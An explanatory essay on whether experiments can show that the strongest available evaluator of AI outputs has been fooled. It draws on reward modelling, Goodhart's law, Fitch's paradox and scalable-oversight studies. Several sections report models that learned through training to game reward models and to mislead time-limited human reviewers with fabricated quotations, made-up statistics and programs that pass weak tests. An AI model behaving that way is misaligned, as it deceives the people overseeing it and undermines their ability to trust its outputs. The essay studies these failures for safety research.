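# Can an Experiment Show That the Best Available Evaluator Has Been Fooled?

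## Evaluators, proxies and ground truth

In AI safety research, an evaluator is any person, model, test or procedure that passes or scores the output of an AI system. Developers rely on evaluators during training, where the score determines what the system learns to do, and afterwards, when they decide whether the system is good enough to use. Evaluators make mistakes. A reviewer can approve a program that crashes, and a test can leave out the one input that makes the program fail. An evaluator has been fooled when it passes a bad output, whether or not anyone intended to fool it.

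To show that an evaluator has been fooled, researchers need another way to know that the output was bad, and they usually use a better-informed evaluator. This works well for weak evaluators, but it is much less clear what experiment could do the same for the best available evaluator, because by definition nobody has a better one to check it against.

### How a model learns from an evaluator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of training a language model on people's judgments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) outlines the process. People rate a set of outputs, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to imitate those ratings, and they then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers need the reward model because training requires scores for far more outputs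 than people could read.

Usually the raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and developers adjust the reward model until its numbers predict the raters' choices according to a simple formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives an answer an 88% chance. Once the reward model, r, predicts the raters' choices well enough, it replaces them in training. The language model writes answers, r scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, so they maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Quality enters this calculation only through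 r. If the raters preferred confident prose, r will probably give it higher scores, and the language model will learn to write confidently.

Developers also train models on the verdicts of AI judges, or on automatic checks that compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys all of these methods and finds a version of the same weakness in each. Human ratings reduce many considerations to one number. A model trained by an AI judge picks up the judge's blind spots, and a check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it. A second survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), similarly describes the scores of reward models and AI judges as proxies for the intended objective.

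### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for what someone wants. In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats, so they paid residents one cent for every rat tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but there were also reports of live rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats for the bounty. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to introduce the term proxy failure, defined as a divergence between proxy and goal that need not be a total breakdown. In AI training, proxy failure means that the score rises or stays high while the outcome developers want does not.

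Wang and colleagues define the gap between the two as the true value of an output minus its proxy score. A gap does no harm if it is the same for every answer. A reward model that overrated every answer by two points would still rank the best one first, and training would proceed as if the scores were right. The gap causes problems when the reward model overrates some answers more than others, because the language model can then raise its score by producing more of the most overrated ones.

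Goodhart's law is the general form of this worry. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, that is too strong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Where very large errors are not rare enough, a search for the highest score tends to find outputs with large errors instead of high quality. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. This line of work at first assumed that the error was unrelated to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that the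 nature of the effect stays the same when extreme values of both goal and error are rare. A high score after heavy optimisation is therefore a reason to suspect failure, but it does not prove it.

### One program, four evaluators

Suppose a model has to write a program that takes a set of coin values and an amount, and returns the smallest number of coins that add up to that amount, or −1 if no combination does. The model writes a program that repeatedly takes the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount left.

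Four evaluators check the program. The one that takes the least effort is a pair of simple tests. The program passes both, correctly answering three coins for an amount of 12 with coins of 1, 5 and 10, and three for an amount of 9 with coins of 1, 2 and 5. The second evaluator is a reviewer with ten minutes, who tries a few more everyday coin sets, gets correct answers and approves the program. The third is an expert with a week, who tries to prove that taking the largest coin always works and finds a counterexample. With coins of 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, the program uses 4, 1 and 1, although two coins of 3 would do. The last is a full test suite, which includes a similarly odd coin set and rejects the program at once.

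Wen and colleagues ran an experiment close to this set-up. They distinguish true correctness, human approval and an automatic reward that imitates approval. They trained a model to write programs that pass the two simplest tests for each problem, then gave student reviewers, who could write and run their own tests, ten minutes per program. The full test suites averaged 34 tests. After training, the model could produce wrong programs that passed all three to five tests a reviewer wrote, whereas its wrong programs from before training typically failed the reviewer's first test.

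One evaluator can be stronger than another in several ways. The expert has more time than the reviewer and probably more skill. The suite has more information, because someone worked out the right answers in advance for inputs the reviewer would not think of. A better method can make up for having less time, skill and information. If the reviewer spent the ten minutes writing a slow program that tries every combination of coins, and compared the two programs on thousands of random inputs, they would find the flaw without any proof.

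The four evaluators also can't be ranked neatly, because the expert and the suite each catch errors the other misses. Two more programs for the same task show this. The first has sound logic but calls itself again for every coin it adds, so it crashes on an amount of 5,000 in coins of 1, because the programming language limits how deeply such calls can nest. The expert is reading for logic and overlooks this, but the suite includes a large amount and exposes it. The second program gives the right answer when the coins can make the amount, but returns a huge meaningless number instead of −1 when they can't, as with 9 from coins of 4 and 6. The suite contains no such case, but the expert checks the program against the wording of the task and spots the problem.

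| Evaluator | Takes the largest coin first | Crashes on large amounts | Mishandles impossible amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simple tests | pass | pass | pass |
| Reviewer with ten minutes | pass | pass | pass |
| Expert with a week | reject | pass | reject |
| Full test suite | reject | reject | pass |

One evaluator ranks above another if it catches every bad output that the other catches and at least one more, without rejecting good outputs that the other accepts. The last condition is needed because an evaluator that rejected everything would catch every bad output. On these three programs, the expert and the suite both rank above the reviewer, but neither ranks above the other. The evaluator hierarchy is therefore a partial order, which is an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked.

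The best available evaluator is the strongest evaluation that anyone could obtain at a given time, at any cost unless someone states a budget. Here that is the expert and the suite together, with somebody investigating each disagreement. If the suite alone passed a bad program, that is weak evidence that the best available evaluator would be fooled, because the expert might have caught the problem.

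Real software projects show the same pattern. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents of 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how erratic such decisions are (they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted). Many of the objections concerned style, which does not affect whether the code works, but in other cases the maintainers found that a change did not fix the problem, which the tests had missed. The maintainers also reviewed changes for 27 issues where the changes had failed the tests, and for one issue they judged that the tests had rejected valid work.

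Maintainers can also misjudge changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Timing the software showed that 9 of 30 changes had brought no significant gain or had made it slower. Timing is a crude way to evaluate code and can't show whether it is readable, but here it revealed mistakes about speed that people who knew the projects well had missed.

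Every experiment that scores an evaluator has to treat some verdict as correct. That verdict is the experiment's ground truth, and whatever supplies it is the reference evaluator. For Wen and colleagues' programming problems, the reference evaluator is the full test suite, and a program counts as correct if it passes every test. Such a suite can give wrong verdicts. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that cover too little, so incomplete solutions pass. Others have tests that require details the task never mentioned, so correct solutions fail.

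In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) check an AI judge against a panel of three more capable models. They treat the panel as a stronger reference, but not as the truth. The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, scoring around 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

### Errors, exploited errors and deception

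An evaluator's error exists whether or not any model produces an output that triggers it. The two simple tests would pass the largest-coin-first program even if no model ever wrote it. Many errors stay harmless because no model triggers them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a judge can have serious flaws that training never exploits.

An exploited error is one that optimisation has found and made common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes how this happens when an automatic check supplies the reward. The model's average reward is the share of its outputs that pass, which includes both correct outputs and wrong outputs that pass anyway, which the paper calls accepted errors. Training rewards both equally, so the score can rise through an increase in either. Suppose a model starts with 50% correct outputs and 10% accepted errors,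 for a score of 60%. If training takes it to 40% correct and 45% accepted errors, the score rises to 85% even though fewer outputs are correct. The evaluator has the same flaws as before, but the model's outputs now trigger them more often.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed the difference in practice. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, with an AI judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected. With a weak judge on the medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Both judges made errors, but only the weak judge's errors made up a growing share of what the model was learning.

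Part of the rise probably occurred because the model had made all the real improvements it could and had only mistaken credits left to gain. But its answers also seem to have got worse. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Deception also requires that the model produce an output in order to give the evaluator a false belief. None of the results above depend on this. John and colleagues point out that people often game a measure on purpose, but that proxy failure in machine learning needs no such intention. If the reward is for passing two simple tests, the largest-coin-first program receives as much as a correct one, and it is shorter and easier to find. A model could come to favour it without representing a reviewer at all. Wen and colleagues base their claim that models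 learn to mislead people on the effect on the reviewers, and by calling the behaviour "unintended" they mean that the developers did not intend it.

A model's motives do not settle whether an evaluator has been fooled, though they matter a great deal for other questions in AI safety, such as whether the model would behave differently when nobody is checking. A model may submit a correct program even when it means to deceive, or a broken one without having any intentions at all. The difficulty with the best available evaluator requires only that it makes errors and that those errors are exploited, so it would remain even if no model ever deceived anyone.

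## The argument that failure at the top cannot be demonstrated

The claim that nobody could show the best available evaluator being fooled rests on a short argument:

1. To show that an output fooled an evaluator, someone needs good grounds for holding that the output is bad.
2. Those grounds come from a method available to the experimenter.
3. Any method available to the experimenter belongs to the best available evaluator.

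So the evaluator that the output fooled was not the best one.

In the coin example, an experimenter can use the full test suite to show that the reviewer was wrong to approve the largest-coin-first program. But the best available evaluator is the expert and the suite together, so it rejects the program. The experimenter still doesn't know whether that evaluator approves any bad program.

The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that the best available evaluator gives every result its proper weight. Otherwise, the evaluator could have access to a method and ignore its result, and the conclusion would not follow. The assumption seems fair, since an evaluation that overlooked good evidence would not be the best obtainable. It also covers methods that give wrong verdicts. In METR's study of code changes, maintainers judged that the tests for one issue had rejected valid work. An experimenter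 with only the tests would have had some reason to call that work bad, but the maintainers' evidence outweighs the test results.

### Grounds and methods

An output can fool an evaluator without anyone having reason to suspect it. Premise 1 is only that showing this requires grounds. Someone who rejected programs by tossing a coin would sometimes be right about a program that the expert and the suite had both passed, but nobody could tell the correct rejections from the mistaken ones.

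The grounds can fall short of proof. A user's complaint that a program gave too many coins, for example, is some evidence against the program. But the complaint doesn't help the experimenter, because the best available evaluator would also take it into account.

Premise 2 depends on what "method" means. If it means examining the output, as the reviewer, the expert and the suite all do, the premise is false. An experimenter can know that a program is bad from having broken it on purpose, and an engineer can know that a bridge design was bad because the bridge fell down. If "method" covers every way of finding something out, including keeping records and waiting for consequences, premise 2 is trivially true. Premise 3 is then a much stronger claim, because it implies that the best available evaluator has the experimenter's private records and knows what will happen later. The argument fails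 if it uses the narrow meaning in one premise and the broad one in the other. It has a better chance with the broad meaning in both, but then it depends mostly on premise 3.

### Three meanings of "best available"

People use "best available" in at least three ways, and premise 3 does not hold on all of them.

It can mean the best evaluator that developers can afford to use throughout training. Premise 3 is then false, because an experiment needs verdicts on only a sample of outputs, so an experimenter can spend far more on each one. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms taken from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The researchers considered this too expensive to repeat for every new AI reviewer, so for their public benchmark they gave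 part of the job to an AI judge. They could still check AI judges against the scientists on a sample. Experiments of this kind can show that an affordable evaluator fails, which matters because affordable evaluators usually supply the reward in training.

The phrase can also mean the best evaluation obtainable now, however much money or effort it takes, as it did in the coin example. Premise 3 then holds almost by definition, because using a method in an experiment shows that it can be obtained. Planted errors are a possible exception, because the experimenter identifies them from a record of the tampering, and ordinary outputs have no such record. Evidence that turns up on Friday can also show that the best evaluator available on Monday passed something bad.

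In the broadest sense, the best available evaluator includes every method anyone will ever have and every consequence anyone will ever observe. Nobody could ever show that this evaluator had failed, because whatever they used to show it would already be part of the evaluator. But nobody can use it either, because a developer deciding whether to release a model has only the methods and observations available at the time.

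| Meaning of "best available" | Does premise 3 hold? | How someone could show a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable throughout training | No | Spend more per output on a sample |
| Obtainable now at any cost | Yes, with planted errors as a possible exception | Wait for evidence about today's verdicts |
| Obtainable at any future time | Yes | No way remains |

Premise 3 also depends on the best available evaluator being a pool of evaluators. In the coin example, only a combination that includes the expert ranks above the expert. If "best" meant the best single evaluator, that would be the expert, and the argument would fail because an experimenter could use the suite to show that the expert had missed the crash on large amounts.

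Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a mathematical account of pooling that describes an evaluator by the inputs it can't tell apart. Such inputs form groups, and the evaluator must give the same verdict on every input in a group, because its verdict depends only on what it perceives of the input. One evaluator is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. A pool of two evaluators separates every pair that either one separates, so it can be sharper than both, as it is when the expert and the suite are pooled.

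Mahran reaches a conclusion similar to the numbered argument's. Finding out what an evaluator can't distinguish requires a sharper evaluator, which has its own limits, and this regress has "no privileged end point". There is also no warning sign, because a pass from an evaluator too coarse for a task looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one.

But evaluators who can tell two programs apart may still misjudge which one is right. When the expert and the suite disagree, somebody has to work out which one made the mistake, and that person can get it wrong. A real pool can therefore have all the evidence it needs and still pass a bad program. A more careful look at the same evidence could then expose the error without any new method. The argument holds only if evaluators use the available methods ideally, which no actual group can guarantee.

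### Fitch's paradox

The argument resembles a proof about knowledge that the logician Frederic Fitch published in *A logical analysis of some value concepts* (1963). A footnote there credits the proof to an anonymous referee of an earlier paper that Fitch never published. *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (Brogaard and Salerno, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) identifies the referee as the logician Alonzo Church. The proof shows that if every truth can be known, then every truth is in fact known, which is absurd. The absurdity arises from statements of the form "p is true, and nobody ever knows that p".

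*Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) notes that the reasoning doesn't depend on anything special about knowledge. It works for any operator with two properties, and detection has both. Let p be a claim such as "this program gives a wrong answer", let Dp mean "the best available evaluator has detected that p", and let ¬ mean "not". The two assumptions are:

- **Distribution:** if the evaluator has detected that p and q, it has detected that p and it has detected that q.
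- **Factivity:** if the evaluator has detected that p, then p is true.

Like "know", "detect" is factive, which means it applies only to successes. An evaluator that rejects a good program has made a mistake rather than detected an error.

Now suppose that the evaluator has detected the whole statement "p, and p is undetected":

1. D(p and ¬Dp), by supposition.
2. Dp and D¬Dp, from line 1 by distribution.
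3. Dp and ¬Dp, from line 2, applying factivity to its second half.
4. Line 3 is a contradiction, so the supposition is false: ¬D(p and ¬Dp).

The proof uses only logic and the two assumptions, so no improvement to the evaluator could get round it. But p can still be true while the evaluator misses it. Line 3 is contradictory because it requires the evaluator to both detect p and not detect it. The proof also allows the evaluator to detect p tomorrow, though the statement it could not detect, that p is true and undetected, would then no longer be true.

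The contradiction also disappears when the statement is about a different evaluator. Let Wp mean "the reviewer with ten minutes has detected that p". If the best available evaluator detects that "p and ¬Wp", then p is true and the reviewer missed it, which is consistent. Most experiments on evaluators show something of this form. Similarly, Friday's evaluator can detect that a program was bad and that Monday's evaluator missed it.

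The philosopher Dorothy Edgington responded to the paradox with a related distinction, between the situation in which someone knows something and the situation their knowledge is about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an onlooker at a card game can know that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows it. Edgington applied the distinction to what people in merely possible situations might know about the actual one. Critics replied that nothing causally connects the two, so it is unclear how thinkers in another possible world could have thoughts about ours in particular. This objection does not affect later discoveries, because Monday and Friday belong to the same world and records connect them.

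Fitch's proof is therefore more secure than the numbered argument, but it establishes less. It applies to one evaluator at one time, and it allows an onlooker to know what that evaluator cannot. The numbered argument rules this out with premise 3, which counts anything an onlooker knows as part of the best available evaluator.

Rejecting the two assumptions doesn't help much. Some philosophers, including Robert Nozick, have rejected distribution, denying that knowing a conjunction means knowing each part of it, but others have found versions of the paradox that don't need it. Someone might instead object to factivity, since real evaluators make false judgments. But the same contradiction follows if the evaluator only judges, rather than knows, that "this program is bad and I have not judged it bad", provided it keeps an accurate record of its own verdicts.

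### Knowing that some errors exist

Fitch's proof and the numbered argument both concern a particular output. Neither rules out knowing that an evaluator has passed some bad outputs.

In symbols, the evaluator would have to detect that there is some p such that p and ¬Dp. Distribution splits a statement joined by "and", but here the "and" is inside "there is some p". The evaluator has not detected any particular p, so the proof can't start. Philosophers on both sides of the debate about Fitch's paradox want to keep the truism that people don't know everything. Likewise, an evaluator can consistently know that it misses things.

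Suppose the best available evaluator passes 500 programs, and there is good evidence that each has a 2% chance of being bad, independently of the others. It is reasonable to pass each program, since each is very probably good. But the expected number of bad programs is ten, and the chance that all 500 are good is 0.98 to the power of 500, or about 1 in 24,000. We can therefore be almost certain that the evaluator has passed bad programs without being able to identify one. Getting evidence for the 2% figure is the difficult part. Past mistakes that were discovered give an estimate, but only for the kinds of mistakes that get discovered. No estimate is needed when an evaluator has approved two contradictory answers, since it must be wrong about at least one.

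The numbered argument fails for claims of this kind. The best available evaluator has evidence that some of the 500 programs are bad, but that evidence doesn't give it a reason to reject any particular one. It can therefore remain the best available even though people know it makes errors.

Knowing that some programs are bad is less useful than knowing which ones are. Developers can't repair a program they can't identify, or use it to teach the evaluator what to look for. If they know only that errors exist, they also can't tell whether the number of bad programs among the 500 was higher after training than before, say two hundred instead of ten. Showing proxy failure requires evidence of that change.

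### What makes an output bad

The argument so far depends on the assumption that outputs can be bad whether or not anyone can tell. Some definitions of failure rule this out. If failure means disagreeing with a stronger evaluator, the strongest evaluator can't fail, even if it is terrible, because there is nothing stronger. This conclusion follows from the definition and gives developers no reason to trust their software.

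Failure can instead mean that an evaluator's judgment doesn't match the facts or what people want. For example, the smallest number of coins worth 1, 3 or 4 that add up to 6 is two, whatever any evaluator concludes. On this definition, the best available evaluator can fail without anyone noticing.

What people want is harder to define than a number of coins. If a bad output is defined as one that people would reject if they knew everything about it, "everything" has to be limited to truths that people can know. One truth about an output might be that it has a flaw nobody ever knows about, and nobody could know that truth. Fitch's paper dealt with a similar problem in defining value. Fitch proposed, roughly, that something is valuable to a person if there is a truth that would make the person desire it if they knew it. When nobody could know the truth in question, "If she knew this, she would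 desire that" has an impossible condition, so it counts as true whatever "that" is. Everything would then be valuable, so Fitch limited the definition to truths that people can know.

Philosophers disagree about whether a claim can be true if nobody could ever find out that it is. Realists say it can, and their best evidence is the experience of finding a mistake. The largest-coin-first program returned three coins for an amount of 6 before the expert thought of trying it, and the expert's discovery didn't change the program. It is hard to see why the program would have been any better if nobody had ever been able to try that case. Realists can also use Fitch's proof, which shows that if every truth were knowable, every truth would be known. Some truths plainly aren't known, so some truths can't be known. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls the result an "embarrassment" for theories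 that tie truth to knowledge, but no threat to common sense.

Verificationists hold that a statement is true only if someone could in principle verify it. Michael Dummett, a leading defender of such views, applied this to truth in general, but it is most persuasive for judgments of quality. Suppose that no reader, however patient and well informed, could ever find a fault in an essay, and that nobody who relied on it could ever have cause to regret it. A realist may say that the essay could still be bad. The verificationist asks what would make it bad, and there doesn't seem to be a good answer. This kind of badness also wouldn't matter to developers, because they could not respond to it.

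Verificationists do not have to trust today's best evaluator, because their principle concerns what somebody could know at some time. They can accept that the evaluator was fooled if there was any possible way to find out. They disagree with realists only about errors that nobody could ever detect.

They also have replies to Fitch. Neil Tennant limits the principle to statements that people can know without contradiction, which excludes "p, and nobody ever knows that p". Critics have called this restriction ad hoc. Tennant answers that the excluded statements are unknowable for purely logical reasons, and that the interesting question is whether more ordinary truths could be unknowable. This seems right for evaluators, since "This program gives a wrong answer" is an ordinary statement and nothing in Fitch's proof suggests that such an error is undetectable.

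The restriction may not save the principle, though. Brogaard and Salerno derive Fitch's result without the excluded statements. They assume that a statement is true exactly when someone could know it, and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. If p is true, someone could know p, and could therefore know that someone knows p. So "someone knows that p" is knowable, and therefore true.

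Other verificationists adopt intuitionistic logic, in which disproving the denial of a statement does not prove the statement. Fitch's reasoning then shows that no truth is unknown, but not that every truth is known. Some verificationists accept that result, but their position still implies that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. By that reasoning, a program has no flaw if nobody ever finds one, which is very hard to believe.

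The realist's case is much stronger than the opposing one for claims like "this program returns too many coins". It is less clear that the best possible judges could be wrong about whether an essay is good or a criticism is important. Experiments on evaluators often include both kinds of claim.

### How an experiment fixes its own top

Kim and colleagues asked their scientists whether each criticism of a paper was correct, how significant it was and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They then tested whether AI models could make the same judgments, using 908 criticisms that two scientists had each judged independently.

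The researchers went through the disagreements between the scientists and one of the models, GPT-5.4, and counted 54 errors by the model on correctness. In 41 cases it had rejected a criticism that both scientists accepted, and in 13 it had accepted one that both rejected. They counted a verdict as an error because it disagreed with both scientists, so a model that was right in all 54 cases would have received the same score as one that was wrong in all 54. An experiment scored this way can show that the model was fooled but not that the scientists were.

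Some of the errors look real. In one case the model supported its verdict with a confidence interval that it had apparently made up, whose lower bound was above its upper bound. Other cases are more debatable. One reviewer had complained that a paper's main text did not refer to several figures. The model rejected the complaint because the text cites all six main figures. Both scientists accepted the complaint, and the researchers explain that the reviewer's real concern was that the text did not discuss the figures meaningfully. That is a sensible reading, but the model was right about the reviewer's literal claim.

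The scientists also disagreed about correctness on 129 of the 908 criticisms. To calculate accuracy over the whole set, the researchers treated one scientist's verdicts as the right answers. By that standard, the other scientist was 85.8% accurate and the model Claude Opus 4.7 was 87.9% accurate. If the second scientist's verdicts are the right answers instead, the first scientist is 85.8% accurate and the model is 85.3% accurate. The differences are small, but whether the human or the model looks like the better judge depends on which scientist's verdicts the researchers treat as correct.

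The choice matters more for significance. The scientists agreed with each other on only 59.9% of the criticisms they compared, and the models agreed with the scientists between 54% and 65% of the time. But the models agreed with one another at least 85% of the time, so they seem to share a standard that differs from the scientists'. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence about which standard is closer to a true one. A verificationist might doubt that a true standard exists.

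Finding out whether the scientists were wrong in any of the 54 cases would require better evidence about the papers, perhaps from rerunning an analysis or questioning the people who did the work. If that evidence overturned the scientists' verdicts, it would replace them as the ground truth, and the same question would then apply to it.

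## Checking a weaker judge against a better-placed one

Researchers have compared weaker judges with better-placed ones to find ways to help the weaker judges and to measure how far training can mislead them.

### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform people at the task in hand. It is hard to study directly, because if nobody can judge a system's work, nobody can tell whether a method of supervising it succeeded. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, which avoids this difficulty by using tasks that some people can still judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops the proposal and reports a first, simplified experiment.

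The experiment involves two groups of people. Non-experts lack some knowledge or skill that the model has, and experts can judge its work reliably. The non-experts try to get dependable work out of the model by questioning, prompting or training it. They may not get any help from the experts, including from anything the experts have already written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts assess the result.

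Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice. People with no medical training would try to make a language model give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. They might accept only answers that stay consistent when they rephrase the question. Clinicians would then review the advice.

The ban on expert help matters because the non-experts stand in for people who might supervise a system that no expert can check. If clinicians corrected them, the method might work only because of those corrections. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision, so no evaluator in the experiment ranks above the experts. If the experts and non-experts shared a mistaken belief about a drug, the experiment would count the resulting advice as a success.

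The first experiment left retraining out of the design, so participants could only talk to the model, and it used existing answer keys instead of experts. A data-labelling company recruited ten people, five for each of two tasks. One task used questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five. They answered 100 questions alone and another 100 with a chat assistant.

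| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, although the researchers considered the method far too unreliable for serious use. On 84 of the exam questions, the combined vote showed the highest confidence the scale allowed, but it was right only 81% of the time, which means it was wrong on about 16 of them. In some conversations, participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible and the participants had no good way to check.

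The researchers dropped one participant from each task because these two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. This fits the design, which needs judges weaker than the model, but it also makes it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which people supervising a system that no one can check would not. This probably made little difference, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

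### Three minutes against no time limit

Wen and colleagues used the same collection of stories in a reading study that asked whether training a model on people's judgments makes those judgments worse. They ran it alongside the study in which students reviewed programs for ten minutes. Both studies compare true correctness, which the paper calls the oracle reward or R\*, with approval by time-limited reviewers and with the automatic training reward. They expected approval to rise along with the training reward, because a reward that imitates human judgment would probably share its weaknesses. They expected R\* to improve much less.

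In the reading task, each question had two answers, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. A small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five reviewers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, saw the story, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for training the model. The task-specific reward imitated earlier judges' ratings of arguments about these stories, and the general reward was learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

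For programming, ten students with Python experience reviewed the programs. The training reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward imitated the reviewers well, correlating with their verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one reviewer and another. The full test suite correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49, so the verdicts were closer to the two simple tests than to correctness.

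Reviewers judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
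| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of outputs that reviewers accepted, rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The error rate, the share of outputs on which a reviewer disagreed with R\*, reached 58.5% with the task-specific reward, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise can't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

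Reviewers still put in the effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds on average) than on those written before it (540 seconds). But the model's outputs had changed. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or included irrelevant made-up quotations. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the made-up evidence was more convincing. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer because the argument cited statistics that the model had made up. The programs also became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which the programs passed.

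In the reading task, R\* is itself a human judgment, because the correct answer to each question is the one chosen by a group of three to five people who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues say that an oracle reward usually comes from untimed experts, often several together. In the programming task, R\* comes from running the program on tests, but people without a time limit designed those tests.

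The reading study measures the gap on one task between a single reader, who had three minutes and a persuasive argument on the screen, and a small group, who had as much time as they wanted. After training, the single readers accepted many more of the answers that the groups had rejected. The study doesn't estimate how often the groups were wrong. Inferring a similar gap between the groups and an even better judge would require an assumption that these measurements can't support.

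R\* for reading also covers only the choice of answer. If the model picked the right answer but supported it with an invented quotation, the output counted as correct, and a reviewer who accepted it was not counted as making an error.

### A measured gap with a disputed cause

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work. They reran the reading experiment with the general reward and found the same pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Answers based on the stories would not favour one letter. Wen and colleagues' starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

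The cause was in the code, which cut off each story after a few hundred words, so the model rarely had the passage it needed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave the full and shortened stories to another model, GPT-4o, which judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the shortened versions. With the full story, GPT-4o chose the labelled answer more than 90% of the time, so the labels do not look arbitrary, although a model and human readers can share mistakes. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story.

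In this set-up the model usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could recognise one only by how plausible it sounded. Training could therefore improve little except the persuasiveness of the arguments. Persuasive wrong answers are much less surprising here than in the case Wen and colleagues described, where a standard training process teaches a model to mislead people even though nobody intended it.

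Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then fixed the set-up. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out how much of this came from the story, they kept the new model and the other changes but cut the text again. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the missing text explains most of the difference between learning to answer and not learning. It doesn't fully explain the original result, in which accuracy fell as the reward rose, because this time accuracy didn't fall even with the text missing. Some other change, perhaps the newer model, must have made that difference. The summary of the re-analysis attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing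 text, which is more than this comparison supports. A reward that rises while accuracy stays at chance is also a milder form of proxy failure.

The re-analysis covers only part of the original study. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had a limited computing budget and did not repair the version with the task-specific reward, though they expect it to have the same problem because its reward model was not given the story either. They also did not repeat the human study, so they did not test whether reviewers would find the repaired model's wrong answers more convincing than before. They argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, which seems right for most of the effect. But a model that answers 72% of questions correctly could still have become more persuasive about the other 28%.

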